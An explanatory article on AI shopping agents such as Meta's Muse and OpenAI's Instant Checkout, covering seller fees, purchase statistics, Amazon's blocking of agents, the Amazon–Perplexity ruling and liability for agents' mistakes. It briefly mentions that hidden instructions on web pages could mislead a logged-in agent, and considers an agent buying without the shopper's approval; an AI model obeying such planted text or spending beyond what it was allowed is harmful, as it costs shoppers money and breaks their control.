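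If Meta charges sellers a fee, they may pass it on to customers. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 raincoats a month at $54, of which 100 go through Muse, and Meta charges 5%, or $2.70 a coat and $270 in total. The shop could accept a lower profit. It could raise the price for Muse users alone, by about $2.84, because Meta would take its share of the increase too. Or it could add 27 cents to every coat, in which case the 900 customers who didn't use Muse would pay $243 of the $270, including any who refuse on principle to let an AI agent spend their money. Card fees already work much like this, and many people who pay in cash help cover them without knowing it.

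The shop's response will depend partly on how much competition it faces and partly on whether Muse brings it new customers. Sunny K S argues that sellers could justify paying a fee if it brings profitable extra orders or makes selling less work, but that they will need to tell which orders are extra. If the shop makes $15 on each coat before the fee, it needs 18 of the 100 Muse buyers to be people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere to break even. Compared with not selling through Muse, it would gain $480 with 50 new customers and lose $120 with 10.

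The shop may also take the money from its advertising budget, especially if Muse users no longer see or click on its ads. Most of Meta's income comes from businesses like this one. If the shop covered the $270 by spending $270 less on Instagram ads, Meta would gain no revenue and would still have to pay for the computing.

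## What earlier attempts and sellers' reactions show

Meta wants a fee from sellers when people shop through its AI. OpenAI tried the same thing in ChatGPT a year before Muse and gave up within six months. Its failure is a useful check on the polls because shoppers were looking at real products they could have bought in a few taps.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States on 29 September 2025, starting with American sellers on Etsy. Over a million Shopify merchants were due to follow. *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2025) described the service as a direct challenge to Google. More than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025).

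If the parent had asked ChatGPT for a raincoat, it would have shown her coats from across the web, some with a Buy button. To buy one of those, she would have tapped the button, checked the order, address and payment details, and confirmed. ChatGPT would then have sent the order to the seller through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared format that OpenAI developed with Stripe. The seller would have taken the payment, shipped the coat, handled any return and paid OpenAI a small fee.

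The shopper approved this purchase, and she had more control than she has with Muse because she picked the coat herself. The polls' objections to full delegation shouldn't have applied, yet users clicked the button less than 1% of the time.

Walmart joined in November 2025 with about 200,000 products, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. In March 2026 Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive vice president, told WIRED that products sold inside the chat had conversion rates three times lower than products that required a click to Walmart's site, as PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* reports. (A conversion rate is the share of people who go on to buy.)

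OpenAI confirmed that month that it was closing the service. It said Instant Checkout had fallen short of what it wanted to offer, according to The Keyword. Retailers now build their own apps inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app there runs its shopping assistant, Sparky, and uses the customer's Walmart account, loyalty benefits and Walmart's own payment page. Walmart also planned to put Sparky in Google's Gemini, The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* reports. Etsy told Modern Retail that it was also working on an app, because that would give it more control than OpenAI's template had.

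Retailers drew different lessons. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Gap was adding checkout inside AI chats just as Walmart was dropping it, and that Shopify let merchants sell through the chats but kept checkout on the merchants' own sites.

### Why so few people bought

Shoppers' reluctance is only one possible cause of the low sales. Few sellers joined, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), and that would have kept total sales low. But a shortage of sellers can't explain Walmart's result, since Walmart was the seller on both sides of the comparison. Poor product data probably doesn't explain it either, because Walmart presumably knew its own prices and stock.

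The checkout itself is a more likely cause. Instant Checkout sold one item at a time, and Danker told WIRED that shoppers feared "that they're going to receive five boxes" (excerpted in Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal*). That would put off someone buying toothpaste, socks and a raincoat together, whatever they thought of AI.

The same excerpt defines the conversion rate as the share of users who bought an item that ChatGPT had shown them. Suppose ChatGPT showed 1,000 people a product they could buy in the chat, and another 1,000 a product they had to buy on Walmart's site. If 30 of the second group bought, only about 10 of the first did, even though buying took them fewer steps. Search Engine Land instead describes a comparison with people who had already clicked through to Walmart. Those people would be keener to buy than average, so the result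 would be weaker evidence against buying in the chat. The two sets of products also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

The Walmart shoppers who clicked through were willing to buy something ChatGPT had suggested, but didn't want to pay for it in the chat. This fits the polls in which people trust AI to compare prices but not to place orders, though a clumsy checkout could also explain it. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by comparing subscribers, whose cards it already had on file, with users who had to enter a card. If subscribers bought just as rarely, worry about sharing card details would be a poor explanation.

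I suspect the checkout was the main problem at Walmart, but people may also have gained too little from the service to change their habits. *美国黑五消费* (2026), an analysis of Black Friday by the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that online shops have already made paying easy and that shoppers spend most of their time deciding what to buy. A Buy button in ChatGPT helped them only with paying.

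### OpenAI tries again

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Wallet, which connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). If agents can spend up to the limit without asking again, Wallet allows full delegation, which Muse does not. The polls suggest that full delegation will be harder to sell, since people found spending limits less reassuring than approving each purchase.

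OpenAI also has a direct rival to Muse, an AI assistant called Dots. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that Dots reached the UK on 2 December, about a week after Muse, but only for adults who pay for ChatGPT's Plus or Pro plans. Muse has a free tier, so Dots will reach fewer people at first. But its users already pay OpenAI, so the company has less need for them to buy anything. Dots could also help show how much of the reluctance is about Meta, although its users will be keener than Muse's, which would make the comparison less reliable.

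### Shoppers sent by AI

Most of the impressive holiday figures count people who click a link in an AI tool and arrive at a shop's website, where they choose and buy products themselves. The almost eightfold rise in traffic that Sataua cited is one of these figures. Adobe, whose software tracks visits to retail sites, measured a rise of 693.4% over the 2025 holiday season.

AI traffic grew more slowly in percentage terms in 2026. Huxiu reports that AI traffic on Black Friday was double the previous year's. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that Cyber Monday traffic from AI rose 91% from a year earlier and 1,373% from two years earlier. Adobe had forecast a 159% rise for Thanksgiving Day, according to *AI Tools Are Driving Black Friday Shopping* (Faisal, 2026). Its forecasts for Black Friday and Cyber Monday were slightly too low.

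Percentage growth slowed mostly because the base was larger. For every 100 visitors AI tools sent on Cyber Monday in 2024, Adobe's figures imply about 770 in 2025 and 1,470 in 2026, so the increase was about the same in both years.

On Cyber Monday these visitors were also 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier, and brought in 103% more revenue per visit. That doesn't prove that AI persuaded them, because someone who has already compared ten raincoats in ChatGPT is likely to be nearly ready to buy when she reaches the shop.

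The totals are still modest. Wahba cites a Bain analysis that found AI assistants supply under 1% of retailers' web traffic. If they supplied a full 1% of visits on Cyber Monday, and each of those visits was worth about twice as much as an ordinary one, they would account for about 2% of that day's $15.6 billion, or roughly $310 million.

### Purchases made by AI

AI agents themselves bought far less. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from them between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). A year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period.

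Other counts vary widely. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) attributes one order in 6,150 to agents. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an estimate from Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing arm.

| Source | What the figure covers | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Manic | Black Friday orders | 0.016% |
| Landymore | Value of Stripe payments, set against the 2025 total | 0.05% |
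| Huxiu | Value of online purchases | 0.2% |
| Huxiu | Number of online purchases | 0.4% |
| Lichtenberg | US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday | Under 1% |

The highest precise figure is about 25 times the lowest, probably because the counts cover different shops and detect agents in different ways. Huxiu reports that agents made 0.4% of purchases but only 0.2% of the spending, which would make their average purchase half the usual size. But in the same article, it reports that agents' orders are more than twice the usual size, so the figures probably come from different groups of shops. In every count, agents made fewer than one purchase in a hundred.

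The claim about order size comes from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent placed itself, which makes it the most useful source on who is buying this way:

- Agents placed 197 times as many orders in the five days to Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season.
- Muse placed 53% of agents' orders in the week to 29 November, followed by xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%.
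- The average agent order this peak season was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly.
- Over the previous 90 days, 72% of agents' orders were under $200, and 4% were over $1,000.

Forter puts the average travel order at $509, which supports the suspicion that a few expensive purchases, such as flights, explain the $200 average that Zuckerberg gave for Muse.

The 197-fold growth is so large partly because there were hardly any agent orders in 2025. Huxiu adds that new products and better detection also inflate growth rates like this one.

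Even if Muse had placed all $20 million of the orders Stripe counted, that would be about 87,000 purchases in four days at Forter's average of $229 per Muse order. The Media Leader reports that Muse had 5.2 million daily users by the end of November, so there was at most one such purchase for every 60 daily users. This is a rough estimate, and Stripe's count may miss purchases made through Muse's other ways to pay. Still, most people who "shop" with Muse seem to be searching rather than buying.

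Ernie Tedeschi, who leads economic research at Stripe, gave a reasonable reply when the New York Times asked about the small total. He called this "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who use it "seem to be coming back". Repeat purchases would be good evidence that users like letting an agent buy for them, but he gave no figures, and Stripe earns money when agents buy things.

Agents' mistakes probably also keep the number down. In the autumn Visa asked 22 agents to shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. According to Wahba, only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or a suggestion that suited the shopper. A person who tries an agent twice and gets one bad result may sensibly go back to shopping for herself.

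### Shops that refuse

Some shoppers who are willing to buy through an agent can't do so on the sites they want. Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse and blocked the agent when Meta declined, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

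The security argument has some merit. An agent logged in to a shopper's Amazon account can see her past orders and spend her money, and hidden instructions on a web page might mislead it. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It sells ads on its search pages, and an agent doesn't look at ads the way a person does. In its lawsuit against Perplexity, another AI company, Amazon complained that it had to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, which supported $12 billion in extra sales in 2025, according to a report by the consultancy Kearney, cited by Wahba.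 When Amazon was blocking earlier bots, Digiday quoted Kaziukėnas, the analyst who inspected Muse's code, as saying of AI shopping that "Amazon wants to build it itself".

Resy goes further and threatens to delete the accounts of customers who use automated agents. Axios cites this as an example of services preparing for a flood of agents that repeatedly try to get tickets and reservations. A popular restaurant has a limited number of tables on a Friday, and software that checks for a cancellation every few seconds would beat nearly everyone who checks by hand. Under Resy's threat, a user could lose her account for something her agent did.

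Banks are wary too, with good reason, since they often bear the cost of card fraud. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) describes a warning from a group of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

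### Shops and payment companies that cooperate

PayPal, Shopify, Stripe and Ticketmaster give Muse access, according to PYMNTS. The first three handle payments or run other companies' shops, so they earn more when sales rise, and they have less to lose than Amazon if shoppers stop browsing. Ticketmaster's decision is more surprising because it has long fought ticket bots. It may prefer an agent it can recognise and set rules for to one that pretends to be a person.

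Retail executives sound interested but not excited. Wahba reports that Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of sales, though he wants Target to be "at the forefront" of any change. Kohl's chief executive said the few customers who shop this way spend more than average.

A shop's security software may also mistake agents for spam bots and turn them away. This can happen when agents order through the shop's ordinary web pages. Forter found that 80% of agents' orders went through such pages in the week of Black Friday, up from 15% in early September, before it first detected Muse. Visa, Cloudflare and others are working on ways for an agent to prove who it is. PYMNTS's *The Trust Gap Holding Agentic Commerce Back* describes a scheme from the credit bureau Experian that issues a digital token linking each agent to a verified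 customer and her device. A shop could then admit the parent's agent and keep out a fraudster's.

The low number of agent purchases is therefore a poor measure of consumer reluctance by itself. If the parent asks Muse to order from Amazon and it can't, no purchase is counted, even though she was willing to let Muse buy for her.

### The Amazon and Perplexity case

The main American ruling on shopping agents came on 4 August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside an order against Perplexity. Amazon had sued the company over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that could shop in users' Amazon accounts, and in March a district court had ordered Perplexity to stop.

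Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes unauthorized access to computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes how the appeals court analyzed Comet. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under this law. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this the right conclusion.

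Muse, by contrast, browses from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers do contact the shop's. Cooley warns that agents which don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Meta could reply that the virtual machine is in practice the user's, and that the user still gives the instructions. But Amazon could cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case that Meta itself won, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook.

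The ruling was also narrow. It was about a temporary order, and the court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon can still sue over its terms of service. The decision doesn't require shops to serve agents, so Amazon can keep blocking Muse by technical means.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta would prefer not to send Muse through web pages. It is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that would set out how customers' agents and businesses' agents can deal with each other securely. Osmonbekov reports that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects the market to move away from agents "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human".

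With such a standard, Muse might ask a shop's agent for a child's raincoat in size 8 that will arrive by Friday, and get back a price, a delivery date and the return terms. That could reduce failed checkouts. If both sides kept a record of the exchange, it would also be easier to tell later whether Muse had asked for the wrong size or the shop had sent it. The standard wouldn't stop Muse from choosing a worse coat, or a shop's agent from overselling one.

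Li said adoption "will likely be uneven", because some businesses don't want to give up their relationship with customers. A shopper who only talks to Muse may not remember which shop sold her a coat, and Meta would have more say over which shop gets her next order. OpenAI and Google already have their own standards, so shops also have to decide which ones to support. Walmart has worked with all three companies, which suggests that it doesn't want to depend on any one of them.

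### Who pays for a wrong purchase

American card law was written for thieves and bad sellers. The Truth in Lending Act, which sets the $50 limit on a credit card holder's liability, counts a use as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no authority from the cardholder and she got no benefit from it. The Fair Credit Billing Act lets her dispute a charge if the seller didn't deliver the goods as agreed. No court appears to have applied either law to a shopping agent, but they would probably work like this for the $54 raincoat:

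| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief copied her card number and used it | Her bank or the shop, apart from $50 at most |
| The shop sent a different coat from the one Muse ordered | The shop, once she disputes the charge |
| Muse ordered size 12 and she approved it | She does, unless the shop accepts a return |
| Muse bought a coat without asking her | Unclear, since she had given Muse the means to pay |

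Shoppers are most likely to face the third case, where the law helps them least. The shop delivered exactly what Muse ordered, and the shopper agreed to pay.

Debit cards and bank transfers are covered by another law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Its protections against unauthorized payments generally don't cover payments made by someone to whom the customer gave her card or login, until she tells the bank that person is no longer authorized. Congress wrote this rule with people in mind, such as a nephew who borrows a card and spends too much. A bank could argue that it also applies to an AI agent with her login.

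Michelle (2026) reports in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that in November major American banks warned customers they could be financially responsible for AI agents' mistakes. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, names Citi, PNC and Citizens. A bank's terms can't remove rights that federal law gives its customers, but most people won't know what those rights cover, and a warning may stop them from complaining.

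The reasoning in the Perplexity case could make this worse for consumers. If an agent is just a tool and the user is the one who visits the shop, it is natural to conclude that she is also the coat's buyer. That doesn't follow automatically, because the court was interpreting a different law. Still, the argument that helps people use agents against a shop's wishes also makes it harder for them to blame anyone else for what the agent buys.

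A shopper who refuses to let an agent pay because she might be stuck with the wrong item has a well-founded worry.

### Forecasts for 2030

PYMNTS reports that nearly half of consumers worry about fraud and identity. The same article cites a projection that agentic commerce will reach $1.7 trillion by 2030, or about $4.7 billion a day. Stripe handled $5 million a day in purchases by agents on one of the busiest weekends of the year. If that was a tenth of all agents' purchases, the total was $50 million a day. To meet the projection, it would have to grow more than 90-fold in four years, or roughly triple every year.

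Lichtenberg reports a steeper forecast from Oteh, who thinks agents could make 10% of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases next year. Huxiu puts their share at 0.4%, so reaching 10% would take 25-fold growth in twelve months. Agents' orders grew faster than that in 2026, but they started from almost nothing, and the arrival of Muse gave them a boost that may not be repeated. Reaching 10% would probably also require Amazon to change its position.

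The $1.7 trillion forecast is easier to believe if it includes every AI-assisted sale, which is how many forecasters use the term. If sales to shoppers sent by AI matched Cyber Monday's estimated $310 million every day, they would need to grow about 15-fold to reach that total. Four more years of growth at 91% a year would multiply them by 13. This calculation overstates current sales by treating every day like the biggest online shopping day of the year, but it also leaves out sales in other countries. EMARKETER forecasts about $144 billion in AI-assisted retail spending in 2029, less than a tenth as much, so professional forecasters are far from agreeing on what they are measuring.
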